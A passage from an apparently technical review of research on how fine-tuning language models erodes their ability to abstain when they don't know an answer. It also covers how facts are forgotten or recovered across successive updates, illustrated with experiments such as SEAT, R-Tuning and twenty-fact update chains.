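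When a training question concerns something the model has never come across, nothing in its weights connects the question to the answer, and that connection is slow to learn. The model can still lower its training loss by learning what the answers to such questions tend to look like. The best guess of this kind is the same for every unfamiliar question:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training examples,

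where sᵢ is the answer attached to example *i* and L is the training loss. In supervised fine-tuning, P_unf is simply the mix of answers that the unfamiliar examples carry. Kang and colleagues called it a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would fall back on it whenever a later question was unfamiliar too.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B, first with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C, equally often. Models trained on either set favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread and the second's towards half B and half C, whichever letter was correct.

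The test with open answers used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The team scored each question's unfamiliarity by sampling 12 answers from the model before fine-tuning and counting the wrong ones. A model fine-tuned on the true answers gave more wrong answers as unfamiliarity rose. When the team relabelled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as unfamiliarity rose, and still answered most familiar questions correctly. The choice of which examples to relabel mattered, because a control model trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity, abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

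The pattern also held in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more probable. The team gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, while abstaining scored 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 3 points on average, so guessing beats abstaining only if *p* is above 0.6. This model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also lost 3 points, guessing could never score lower than abstaining, and the model guessed.

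Kang and colleagues acknowledge that many real questions are partly familiar to the model, and their account doesn't cover these. Relabelling is also harder when answers are long, as incident diagnoses often are, because someone has to remove the unfamiliar details and keep the rest.

### Which models have abstention to lose

The model in these experiments had not been trained to abstain when it did not know an answer. The experiments therefore show how fine-tuning data can teach a model to abstain or fail to do so, but not how an update removes that behavior once the model has learned it.

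*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) showed how rarely such models admit that they do not know. Its method asks a pretrained model every training question, then adds "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model got it right and "I am unsure" if it didn't. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. The team tested models of 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions with no valid answer, such as those about made-up concepts. After R-Tuning, the models refused 87–99% of these questions. The original pretrained models refused only 2–28%, although the prompt told them that they could refuse.

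Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers had mixed effects on these low rates. On questions with false premises, refusals fell from 24% to 6% in LLaMA-13B but rose from 9% to 18% in LLaMA-7B. A model's abstention rate can fall a lot only if it starts high. Models that start high are usually "instruct" models, which their developers have trained to follow instructions and, often, to admit ignorance.

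*AbstentionBench* (2025) found that the leading models of the time struggled to abstain appropriately on most of its datasets, and that larger models did no better. On questions about events after a model's training data ended, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to be worse at abstaining. Because a model may already abstain poorly before an update, measuring abstention beforehand helps a team tell whether the update caused a low score.

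### The SEAT experiment

In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) directly measured the loss of a model's ability to abstain and proposed a way to prevent it. They first checked that two instruct models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, abstained on unfamiliar material, then fine-tuned them on three datasets. PISTOL has 400 questions about 20 invented contracts, and TOFU has 4,000 about 200 invented authors. The third dataset covers news from January to June 2025, after both models' training data ended.

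The test contained 187 unanswerable questions about fictitious things, such as the rules of "the imaginary sport ftszeqohwq". Twenty people judged the responses. A response counted as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to what the question was about. The table shows the share of responses that met both conditions.

| Method | Llama3: PISTOL | Llama3: TOFU | Llama3: news | Qwen2.5: PISTOL | Qwen2.5: TOFU | Qwen2.5: news |
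|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LoRA | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| R-Tuning | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Replay | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| SEAT | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models learned the new material almost perfectly with every method, so the differences between methods do not come from how much they learned. LoRA barely helped preserve their habit of admitting that they do not know. Replay, which here meant adding one unfamiliar question with an abstention as its answer for each new example, preserved much of that habit.

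As an example of what the zeros mean, the team asked Llama3-8B whose death Cardinal Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, but the model's training data ended before then. The original model replied that it was not aware of the announcement and asked for more context. After full fine-tuning on the invented contracts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy". The LoRA version named Ringo Starr, and the replay version named Randy Castillo. The SEAT version still replied that it was not aware of the announcement. The contracts had nothing to do with Farrell, and the model could not have forgotten the event because it never knew about it.

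A bare "I don't know" fails the test used by the human judges, so a low score does not always mean the model made false statements. But full fine-tuning also scored zero on all three datasets in a simple search for common phrases of ignorance, so strict marking is unlikely to explain its low human scores. The judges were also lenient at least once, accepting a SEAT response that explained at length how two invented companies would normally choose a shipping method without saying that the model had no information about them. In the phrase search, SEAT scored between 0.84 and 0.98 and still beat every other method, although its lead over replay was small for Llama3-8B trained on PISTOL (0.84 against 0.79).

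R-Tuning's near-zero scores are hard to reconcile with the 87–99% in the original paper. In the usual version of the method, the model answers first and expresses any doubt in reply to a follow-up prompt. The R-tuned answer to the Farrell question was only "Abraham Accords", with no follow-up. If the judges saw only first answers, the comparison probably understates how well R-Tuning works.

### Why the habit disappears

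Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model's internal representations of questions it cannot answer resemble those of questions it can. They took the internal vector at the last token of each question and plotted these vectors using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which they vary most. In the original Llama3-8B, questions about well-known facts formed one group, and questions about the invented contracts and authors lay apart from it. After full fine-tuning on the contracts, the groups merged, and questions about the invented authors, which the model still could not answer, lay among those it could.

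They also derived a bound that connects abstention to movement of these vectors:

|EA(θ) − EA(θ₀)| ≤ L_S × ‖W_U‖ × average of ‖h_θ(Q) − h_θ₀(Q)‖

Here θ₀ and θ are the weights before and after fine-tuning, and EA is the model's average tendency to abstain, from 0 to 1, on questions where it should. h(Q) is the model's final internal vector for question Q, and W_U is the matrix that turns this vector into a score for each possible next token. L_S limits how fast the tendency to abstain can change as those scores change. If L_S × ‖W_U‖ were 0.05, for example, EA could fall by 0.9 only if the vectors moved by at least 18 units on average.

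So abstention cannot collapse while the vectors stay almost still, but the vectors can move a long way without affecting abstention. The bound also doesn't show that the groups merge, since both can move in the same direction and remain apart. It uses the same W_U before and after training, although full fine-tuning can change that matrix. Shen and colleagues call the bound "intentionally modest", and their argument relies more on the plots.

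A separate experiment casts doubt on what the plots show. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a general question-answering dataset, and also found that it became worse at admitting ignorance. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The probes worked well at every layer of the fine-tuned model, and probes trained on the original model also worked on the fine-tuned one without retraining. The fine-tuned model therefore still represented the difference internally, although it no longer acted on it.

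Both findings can be true. A plot of the main directions of variation may not show a difference that a probe would find in another direction. The test questions also differed. Shi and colleagues trained their probes on questions with false premises, which a model may recognise more easily than a gap in its own knowledge. Still, the probe results make it unlikely that fine-tuning always erases the distinction.

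If the distinction survives, repair should be quick. Shi and colleagues found that honesty rebounded after 60 steps of training on examples that included "I don't know" answers. Part of this rebound may have been a general readiness to refuse. In their main comparison, such training raised the F1 score for spotting false-premise questions from 56.5 to 68.6. This score combines how many of these questions the model caught with how often its refusals were justified. But the gap between its refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions narrowed from 23 to 21 points. On another test, which used questions altered to be unanswerable, the gap widened from 17 to 32 points, so in some cases the model did get better at telling the two kinds apart. Their method resets selected neurons to their original values, with a small correction, and recovered about a third of the lost honesty using 256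 examples.

### How SEAT preserves abstention

SEAT tries to prevent the loss during the update, using only the new training data. It has two parts.

Sparse updating picks a random 20% of the weights before training and trains only those, keeping the other 80% at their original values. This limits how far the model's internal vectors can drift on unrelated questions.

The other part uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each training example, the program makes a copy with a random invented name in place of the subject. Suppose the model is learning the address of Wnzatj SAS, one of the invented companies. The copy asks for the address of a company that appears nowhere in the data. The original model would reply that it has no such information, and training penalises the new model for departing from that behaviour:

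L = L_FT + γ × average KL(p_original ‖ p_new), taken over the altered prompts,

where L_FT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and γ, which the team set to 1, controls the strength of the penalty. The model can then learn the address of Wnzatj SAS without learning to invent an address for every company with a similar name.

Each part of SEAT helped on its own. For Llama3-8B trained on PISTOL, abstention was 0 with ordinary full fine-tuning, 0.63 with the altered-name penalty alone, 0.81 with sparse updating alone and 0.95 with both. SEAT's models still answered 99% of questions about well-known facts correctly, so they were not simply refusing everything. Models trained on the contracts also abstained on 91–94% of questions about the invented authors, and those questions lack obvious clues such as the word "imaginary".

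These results come from single updates on short factual questions. The altered-name penalty also depends on the original model responding well to unfamiliar names. If that model already invents answers, the penalty preserves that behavior.

### Forgetting facts and losing abstention

In the previous section, new facts about name-like places caused far more factual forgetting than new facts about random identifiers, which counts against copied behaviour as the main cause. That result is compatible with Kang's account and the SEAT experiment because the studies tested different questions. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* counted wrong answers to questions the model had previously answered correctly, while Shen and colleagues asked about things the model had never known. Interference between similar names can explain why models lose facts, and they can stop admitting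 that they do not know because their habit of answering has changed. Kaplan and colleagues say that the explanations are not mutually exclusive.

Results on PISTOL hint that forgetting and the loss of abstention are separate effects. PISTOL's company names, such as Jzrcws SA, are nearly as random as the identifiers that caused so little forgetting, yet full fine-tuning on PISTOL removed abstention entirely. The models and training settings differed, so this is only suggestive. A direct test would measure both recall of known facts and abstention on unanswerable questions after the same update.

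A team that updates an incident model can compare new service names with old ones to spot possible interference, but the comparison won't show whether the model will stop admitting that it doesn't know a cause. This may happen however similar the names are, particularly if every training ticket ends with a confident root cause. Including tickets whose cause nobody established could help, because they give the model examples of the right response when evidence is missing.

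### What the training answers teach

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) support Kang's idea with more realistic data in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 3,468 prompts and responses from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They split each response into claims and tested whether the base model could recall them. For one version of the data, another model rewrote the responses without the claims the base model couldn't recall.

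After ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused to write only 4 of 500 biographies, and Wikipedia supported 36% of its claims. After training on responses rewritten to remove unknown claims, it refused 252, and the supported share rose to 56%. Almost all the refusals concerned people or things about which the ordinary model hallucinated. However, the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. The rewriting model could also insert a refusal when too little of a response remained, so some of the training examples were themselves refusals. Removing unknown claims may therefore not be enough by itself to make a model abstain.

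Rewriting the answers to a small number of training examples can make a large difference to how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which training examples most affected abstention in four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. One example asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and its answer offered a vague comparison. The team used these estimates to choose 2.5% of the training examples and rewrote their answers. Replacing the answers with abstentions made the models abstain more often on unanswerable questions, while replacing them with attempts to answer made the models abstain less often. Deleting the same examples, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects. A team that finds bad guesses in its training data may therefore gain more by correcting them than by deleting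 them.

Training a model to admit what it does not know requires deciding what it does know. A single answer is weak evidence of this, because a model can guess correctly by luck or know a fact but answer in the wrong format. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) used a probe to find the questions on which the model's internal state was ambiguous, and trained only on the clearest quarter. On TriviaQA, this raised Llama3-8B's combined score for answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1. On a dataset of real search queries that the model had not trained on, the score rose from 58.7 to 64.0.

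Too much abstention makes a model less useful. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that can also consult retrieved documents, tested three models fine-tuned to abstain. One, with 3 billion parameters, correctly abstained on 89% of unanswerable questions, up from 36%, but attempted only 44% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy across all answerable questions fell from 49% to 23%, though it was about as accurate as before on the ones it attempted. The training made it more cautious without making it much better at telling which questions it could answer.

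Updates make this harder because they change what the model knows. A model that has rightly learned to abstain when asked who owns a new service should stop abstaining once an update teaches it the answer. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested whether confidence estimates reflect such changes, using copies of open models saved at different points in pre-training. On questions that one copy answered correctly and another did not, estimators trained on earlier copies tracked the changes less well than estimators trained on the later copies, even when the earlier estimators looked accurate on the full set of questions. Fine-tuning updates may behave differently, but the result is a reason to sort known from unknown facts again before each update instead of reusing old labels.

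## What builds up over many successive updates

Most of the experiments described so far measured the effect of a single round of fine-tuning. With monthly updates, small losses could add up over a year until the model is much less reliable than a test of any one update would suggest. The losses could also level off, or reverse if later training brings back answers that an earlier round displaced. Few researchers have tracked facts through more than two rounds, and most who did used small models.

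### Short chains

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying text and writing headlines. The models' general knowledge fell further as the team added tasks. The largest BLOOMZ model, with 7.1 billion parameters, scored 33.1% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU at the start and 25.6% at the end. Guessing among four options scores 25%, so further damage would barely have lowered the score. The team tried only one order of tasks, and none of the tasks was meant to teach facts. A low exam score also doesn't show whether a model states falsehoods.

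In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it answered every question about them correctly. They then trained it on a second dataset and asked the original questions again. The table shows the percentage it still answered correctly.

| First set of facts | After LAMA, a set of facts | Average after four sets of facts | Average after five sets of chat, code and maths |
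|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings paired with other strings | 2.1 | 13.5 | 38.9 |
| PopQA (obscure people and things) | 7.7 | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| TriviaQA | 4.3 | 39.8 | 57.9 |

A second set of facts usually did more harm than other material, but after training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model retained only 9.4% of the TriviaQA answers. Retention also varied by model. Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, retained an average of 83% of its PopQA and TriviaQA answers after a second set of facts, but only 15% of the random strings.

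Chen and colleagues also ran a few three-stage runs. After learning the random strings and then two further sets of facts, WebQA and EntityQA, Llama-3-8B retained 37.0% of the strings. In the two-stage runs, it retained 33.8% after WebQA alone and 17.4% after EntityQA alone. If the runs are comparable, the extra stage caused no further loss. This is a reason to doubt that damage simply adds up, although the team did not design the runs to test this.

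### Twenty facts, one at a time

In a longer and more direct test, published in July 2026 as *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model twenty invented facts. One example is that "Zorvathine", an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a fresh LoRA and merged it into the weights before starting the next, so the model went through twenty successive updates.

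The team compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statement training used the same sentence over and over, in two fixed formats. Varied example training used 24 different texts about the fact, including rewordings, question-and-answer pairs, consequences in a practical situation, and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts.

The researchers tested each fact with new questions and marked the answers in two ways. For example, one question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict marking required the conclusion that the cold would melt it, while lenient marking also accepted an answer that only restated the fact. After a single update, lenient scores were 26–28 points above strict ones with repeated statements but only 3–4 points above with varied examples, so training on repeated statements more often left the model able to recite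 a fact but not use it.

The difference between training on repeated statements and training on varied examples grew far larger over successive updates. After the twentieth update, a model taught every fact as a repeated statement correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts under strict marking, compared with 46% for a model taught every fact through varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the scores were 2.9% and 36.8%.

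These end points do not show whether the losses were levelling off. By the end of the chain, the first fact had been through nineteen later updates and the nineteenth through one, for an average of ten. An average of 46% could come from a steady decline with each later update or from an early drop followed by a plateau.

### Later updates decide what survives

Training on varied examples of a fact might help the model store that fact more robustly, or do less harm to the facts it already knows. To separate these possibilities, O'Neill and colleagues independently varied the form of the earlier fact and that of the later ones. They taught one original fact, then the same ten later facts in the same order, and did this for 24 original facts with three training runs each. The table gives strict accuracy on the original fact.

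| Form of the original fact | Ten later facts as repeated statements | Ten later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing the later facts from repeated statements to varied examples raised retention by 37.6 points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing the original fact in the same way lowered retention by 2.4 points, with an interval that includes zero (−9.2 to 4.1). Training a model on varied examples of January's facts may therefore do little to protect them from a February update made of repeated statements.

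The reason for the difference is less certain. O'Neill and colleagues did not control the size of the updates, and 24 training steps on one sentence changed the weights more than 24 steps on varied texts. Larger changes tend to cause more forgetting, so varied data might help because of their variety or because they change the weights less. An experiment would have to match the size of the updates to separate these explanations.

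The team also tried distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the word probabilities of a "teacher". The teacher was a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt, and the student had to match it without the fact in its own prompt. All of these runs used the varied prompts. After twenty updates, accuracy on earlier facts was 13% when the student trained on the teacher's answers, and 27% or 31%, depending on the form of KL divergence, when it trained on its own. All three were below the 46% from ordinary SFT on varied examples.

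Another attempt, O-LoRA, penalized each new LoRA for reading the same internal directions as earlier ones. Their overlap was only 0.0076 without the penalty, on a scale where 1 means identical, so there was little to remove. The penalty reduced it to 0.0029. Accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to establish a benefit. Similar names could still interfere with each other, because the internal vectors for an old and a new subject can overlap even when the LoRAs use separate directions.

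The chain of updates also damaged abilities unrelated to the invented facts, which a team testing only the facts it had taught would miss. After twenty updates with varied examples, the gentler of the two treatments, average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3% on a benchmark of 100 questions in maths, general knowledge and following a required format. The model also became worse at using a new invented fact supplied in the prompt, with strict accuracy falling from 83.3% to 73.9%.

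The invented facts mostly contradicted what the model knew, whereas a new service in an incident update usually contradicts nothing. Each test update contained a single fact, while a monthly batch of incidents may contain hundreds of tickets. Twenty updates add few facts, but at one a month they would span more than a year and a half. The team ran the twenty-fact chains only on the 4-billion-parameter model, so how the losses change with model size is unknown.

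### Answers taken from other facts

When the model in O'Neill and colleagues' study forgot a fact, it often answered with material from a fact taught later instead of saying that it didn't know. At the end of the chain, the model failed every strict question about a repeated-statement fact in 54 of 57 cases (nineteen earlier facts in each of three runs). It gave 327 wrong answers in those 54 cases, and 225 of them (68.8%) contained material from a later fact.

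The paper's main text says that these answers gave the newest fact, but the appendix and its figure caption say that they contained content from a later fact. The appendix is probably correct, since it gives the underlying counts. The share of answers that came from the newest fact is unknown.

Such answers are hallucinations in the sense used here. If a later fact in the chain says that an imaginary bird sleeps underwater, and the model answers a question about Zorvathine by talking about sleeping underwater, it has presented a falsehood as fact when it could have abstained. Some of the remaining 102 wrong answers may have been abstentions, which the team did not count separately, so we can't calculate a hallucination rate from the 1% accuracy. But the 225 answers show that most of the failures in these cases were more than silence or vagueness. An incident model would make the equivalent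 mistake if it blamed an old type of outage on a cause from last month's tickets.

Some trace of the facts remained in the weights. For each fact, the team tracked the log-probability of a standard sentence stating it, scaled so that 0 was the value in the original model and 1 was the value just after the update that taught the fact. In the 54 failed cases, the median at the end of the chain was 0.69. The model therefore typically still assigned the sentence a higher probability than it had before learning the fact, even though it could not answer any question about it.

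The 69% figure sounds like more than it is because the scale is logarithmic. In a made-up example where learning a sentence raises its log-probability from −60 to −10, keeping 69% of that gain leaves it at −25.5, which makes the sentence about five million times less probable than it was just after training. Some of the retained gain may also be unrelated to the particular fact, because nineteen updates on invented statements could make any statement of that kind more probable. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect and doesn't show that the forgotten answers could be recovered.

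### Loss of access and erasure

Other researchers have tested whether models can recover lost facts. When a model fails to produce a fact it once learned, it may have only lost access to the fact, which can still be detected in its weights, or the fact may have been erased. A little training may restore access, but a team has to teach an erased fact again.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used the term "spurious forgetting" for a drop in performance without a matching loss of knowledge. They trained a model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

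To test whether the model still held the knowledge, the team saved copies of it at different points in this training. They fine-tuned each copy for one pass on questions about half of the original people, then tested it on the other half. Questions about the first half could not teach the model the birthdays and employers of the second, so correct answers had to come from knowledge already in the weights. Accuracy on the second half was still nearly 100% for copies saved during the first 150 steps, and 96% for the copy saved at the end. Almost all of the apparent forgetting was therefore a loss of access to knowledge the model still had.

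When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a sequence of eight tasks, accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rose again during training on a later one. They attributed such drops to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. Measuring accuracy after a single update in the sequence can therefore overstate the lasting damage.

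Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested instead whether a forgotten fact is quicker to learn the second time. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a set of invented facts. For comparison, other copies of the model saw the same names and answers equally often, but never paired correctly. All the copies then trained on about 3,000 new facts. The advantage of the copies that had learned the correct pairs shrank early in this training, then partly returned without any further exposure to those pairs. Near the low point, these copies relearned the original facts faster than the others learned them. Prior learning saved about 18% of the training steps needed to teach a fact from scratch.

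The saving is small, less than one step out of about four. Zhou also tested the facts when they were only partly forgotten. The result supports the idea that a model keeps some trace of a fact after it can no longer state it, but that trace would be of little use to an engineer who needs the right answer during an outage.

### Why forgotten facts can come back

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how answers can vanish and return while a model trains only on new facts. They taught a small language model two sets of invented biographies, A and B. They split the possible answers to each kind of question, such as a person's home town, into two groups, and gave people in set A answers from the first group and people in set B answers from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group.

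Recall of set B changed little, but recall of set A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as the model learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new people had answers from both groups, recall of both old sets declined slowly and steadily, without a collapse.

The team reproduced all three phases in an associative memory similar to the one described earlier, where a key stands for the subject of a question. In this version, the keys have something in common:

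kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is the part specific to fact *i*, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. Questions built from one template would have a high α.

At the start of fine-tuning, the errors on the new facts agree with one another, because all of them call for more probability on the second group of answers. Since every key contains μ, a correction for a new fact also moves the internal vector *h*ₐ of every old fact *a*:

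rate of change of hₐ ≈ −α × (average error over the new facts)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old vectors move together. Palit and colleagues call this the common shift. It favours the second group of answers for every question, which hides the facts in set A. But the old vectors keep nearly the same relative positions, so the information that distinguishes one old fact from another survives.

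The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in language models that rescales each internal vector to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it takes up more of that length and leaves less for the part specific to each fact. If the specific part has length 1, adding a shift of length 3 at right angles to it reduces the specific part from 100% of the vector's rescaled length to 1/√10, or about 32%.

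At first, shrinking the specific parts helps the model with the new facts, because those parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned each new person's details, the large shift gets in the way, so further training reduces it. For a shift of size *s*, the team derived

ds/dt = α√d × σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2),

where σ is the size of the specific part and *d* is the number of entries in the vector. γ_sh measures how far the shared direction favours the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions, and γ_ind measures the same for the specific parts. While γ_ind is negative, the shift grows. When the model has learned the new facts, γ_ind turns positive and the shift shrinks, which uncovers the old facts as well. Without normalisation, the simulated memory collapsed and never recovered.

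Erosion, by contrast, happens because each new fact also pushes each old vector by a small amount that depends on how much the specific parts of the two overlap. These pushes keep adding up after the shift has gone. The same interference between similar subjects caused forgetting in the single-update experiments.

To check that the shift caused the collapse, the team took the small language model's output scores and subtracted the part of the change that all the old facts shared. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained.

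They next tested OLMo 2 1B, a model pre-trained on ordinary text, and tracked real facts it could already recall. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered and eroded as before. When they used real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered. They propose that a product's type hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a carmaker, so the shared direction remains useful for the new facts and training never removes it. Even with the product facts, removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

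Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift may be one concrete form of the lost task alignment that Zheng and colleagues described. It may also help explain the conflicting evidence from single updates, where the harm came early in a model trained on biographies but late in Google's PaLM 2. The early harm could be a common shift and the late harm could be erosion, though nobody has tested this on those models.

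The same mechanism might explain the wrong answers in the twenty-fact chain, although this is speculation. An update on a single fact doesn't require the model to distinguish between several new answers, so a shift that favours the new answer for every question would lower the training loss. Nothing would reverse that shift until the next fact replaced it with another. Repeated statements would make this worse than varied examples, which require different responses to different prompts.

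Palit and colleagues describe their simplified memory as deliberately extreme, and expect recovery to be weaker on real data. They tested only one pre-trained model, and their two kinds of new facts differed in more than predictability. Incident data resemble the products more than the random people, since a service's name often hints at its owner or its typical faults. If the explanation is right, a team can't count on further training to restore old answers.

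### Whether damage has to accumulate

In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (May 2026), Wang, Shang and colleagues predict that, without any countermeasure, an update will eventually replace old associations completely. Their theory describes a language model with a single layer, which stores facts as how often each answer occurs with each token of the question. As training continues, these stored frequencies approach those in the current data. The starting weights affect the speed of this change but not the final values.

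Suppose the token "checkout" always went with the Red team in the old data and always goes with the Blue team in the new. A model trained only on the new data ends up predicting Blue, whatever it predicted before. Penalising changes to important weights slows this shift but barely changes the end result. If a tenth of the training data is old, the stored frequencies settle near 10% Red and 90% Blue. Wang and colleagues found the predicted pattern in small multi-layer models too, where a weight penalty delayed the forgetting of invented biographies but didn't prevent it.

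The theory assumes that each update runs until the model stops changing, but practical updates usually end much sooner. It is also hard to reconcile with the recovery experiment of Zheng and colleagues, in which 96% of the old answers were still recoverable after the model had learned about the new people. A network with many layers can apparently keep information that it no longer uses, which a single-layer analysis can barely account for.

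Limited capacity could also force losses to build up. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained models with 6 million parameters mostly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalising changes in their earlier behaviour. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. One pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in one language only by getting worse at the other, because it had almost no spare capacity. Companies often train small models for a very long time to get models that are cheap to run, so some models that teams fine-tune may be nearly full.

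Limited capacity can't explain the losses in the twenty-fact chain. Language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 4-billion-parameter model has room for at least 8 billion bits. Twenty short facts might need a few thousand bits. The same model retained far more of those facts when they came as varied examples.

If interference is the main cause, the overlap formula from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* suggests how the risk might grow along a chain. The following is an inference from that formula, and nobody has measured it. In the formula, the random disturbance to an old fact has a typical size of η√(Sₕ/d), where Sₕ is the total squared overlap between the new facts and the old one. If every update adds the same amount of overlap, *S*, the total after *n* updates is *nS*, and the disturbance becomes

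η√(nS/d) = √n × η√(S/d).

So interference would grow with the square root of the number of updates. Four updates would disturb an old fact twice as much as one, and twelve monthly updates about three and a half times as much.

The number of wrong answers would follow a different curve, because the model gets a fact wrong only when the disturbance exceeds the right answer's lead. One example is a fact whose lead is three times the typical disturbance from one update, assuming normally distributed noise and a single rival answer.

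| Updates | Lead divided by typical disturbance | Chance that the rival answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 9 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 16 | 0.75 | 23% |
| 36 | 0.5 | 31% |

Under these assumptions, the first update looks harmless, but the chance of an error is about fifty times higher by the fourth, so a team that tested only the first would underestimate the later risk. The increase then slows down, and extrapolating from the first nine updates would overestimate the damage at the thirty-sixth.

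Square-root growth assumes that the updates push in unrelated directions. Monthly incident reports may break that assumption, because they share templates and often name the same few teams. If every update pushed an old fact towards the same wrong answer, the disturbances would add up in full, and three updates could do as much harm as nine unrelated ones. The formula only ranks conditions, so a team that wanted the real curve would have to ask the model the same questions about old facts after every update.

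## Updates on dated text from the real world

Most of the experiments so far used invented facts that never went out of date. Real facts change, so if a team skips an update to avoid damage from training, its model gives more outdated answers every month.

### Staleness and the fair comparison

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a precise way to recognise staleness, meaning errors caused by changes in the world after training. It treats the correct answer to a question such as who coaches a football club as a timeline of names, each with start and end dates. A model learns the timeline as it stood at its training cutoff, the latest date in its training data. When asked today, it may name the current coach, a past coach or someone who never held the job.

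If a model names the coach who held the job at the cutoff but has since left, its answer is outdated. If it names someone who never held the job, or who had already left by the cutoff, the error can't be explained by changes since then. An incident team could keep the same kind of timeline for the owner of each service and use it to separate outdated answers from invented ones.

A fair test of an update compares three models: the updated one, a frozen copy from before the update, and one retrained from scratch on all the old and new data. Suppose the updated model's wrong answers rise from 10% to 15% over a year of monthly updates. The updates helped if the frozen copy gets 25% wrong by then, but did harm if it gets 12% wrong. The retrained model shows how much of the remaining error the team could remove with a full retraining.

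### Early measurements

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how quickly a frozen model becomes outdated. They trained pairs of 287-million-parameter models on equal amounts of text. One model in each pair was trained only on text written up to September 2017, while the other's training data also included text from 2018 and 2019, the test period. They compared the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

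The older model's perplexity was 6–16% higher, depending on the kind of text, and the gap widened with time. A model with 60% more parameters became outdated just as fast. Being outdated made the model worse at closed-book questions about who held government posts, but made no difference when the prompt contained the news article with the answer. Continuing to train on new articles slowed the decline, but made the model forget older text.

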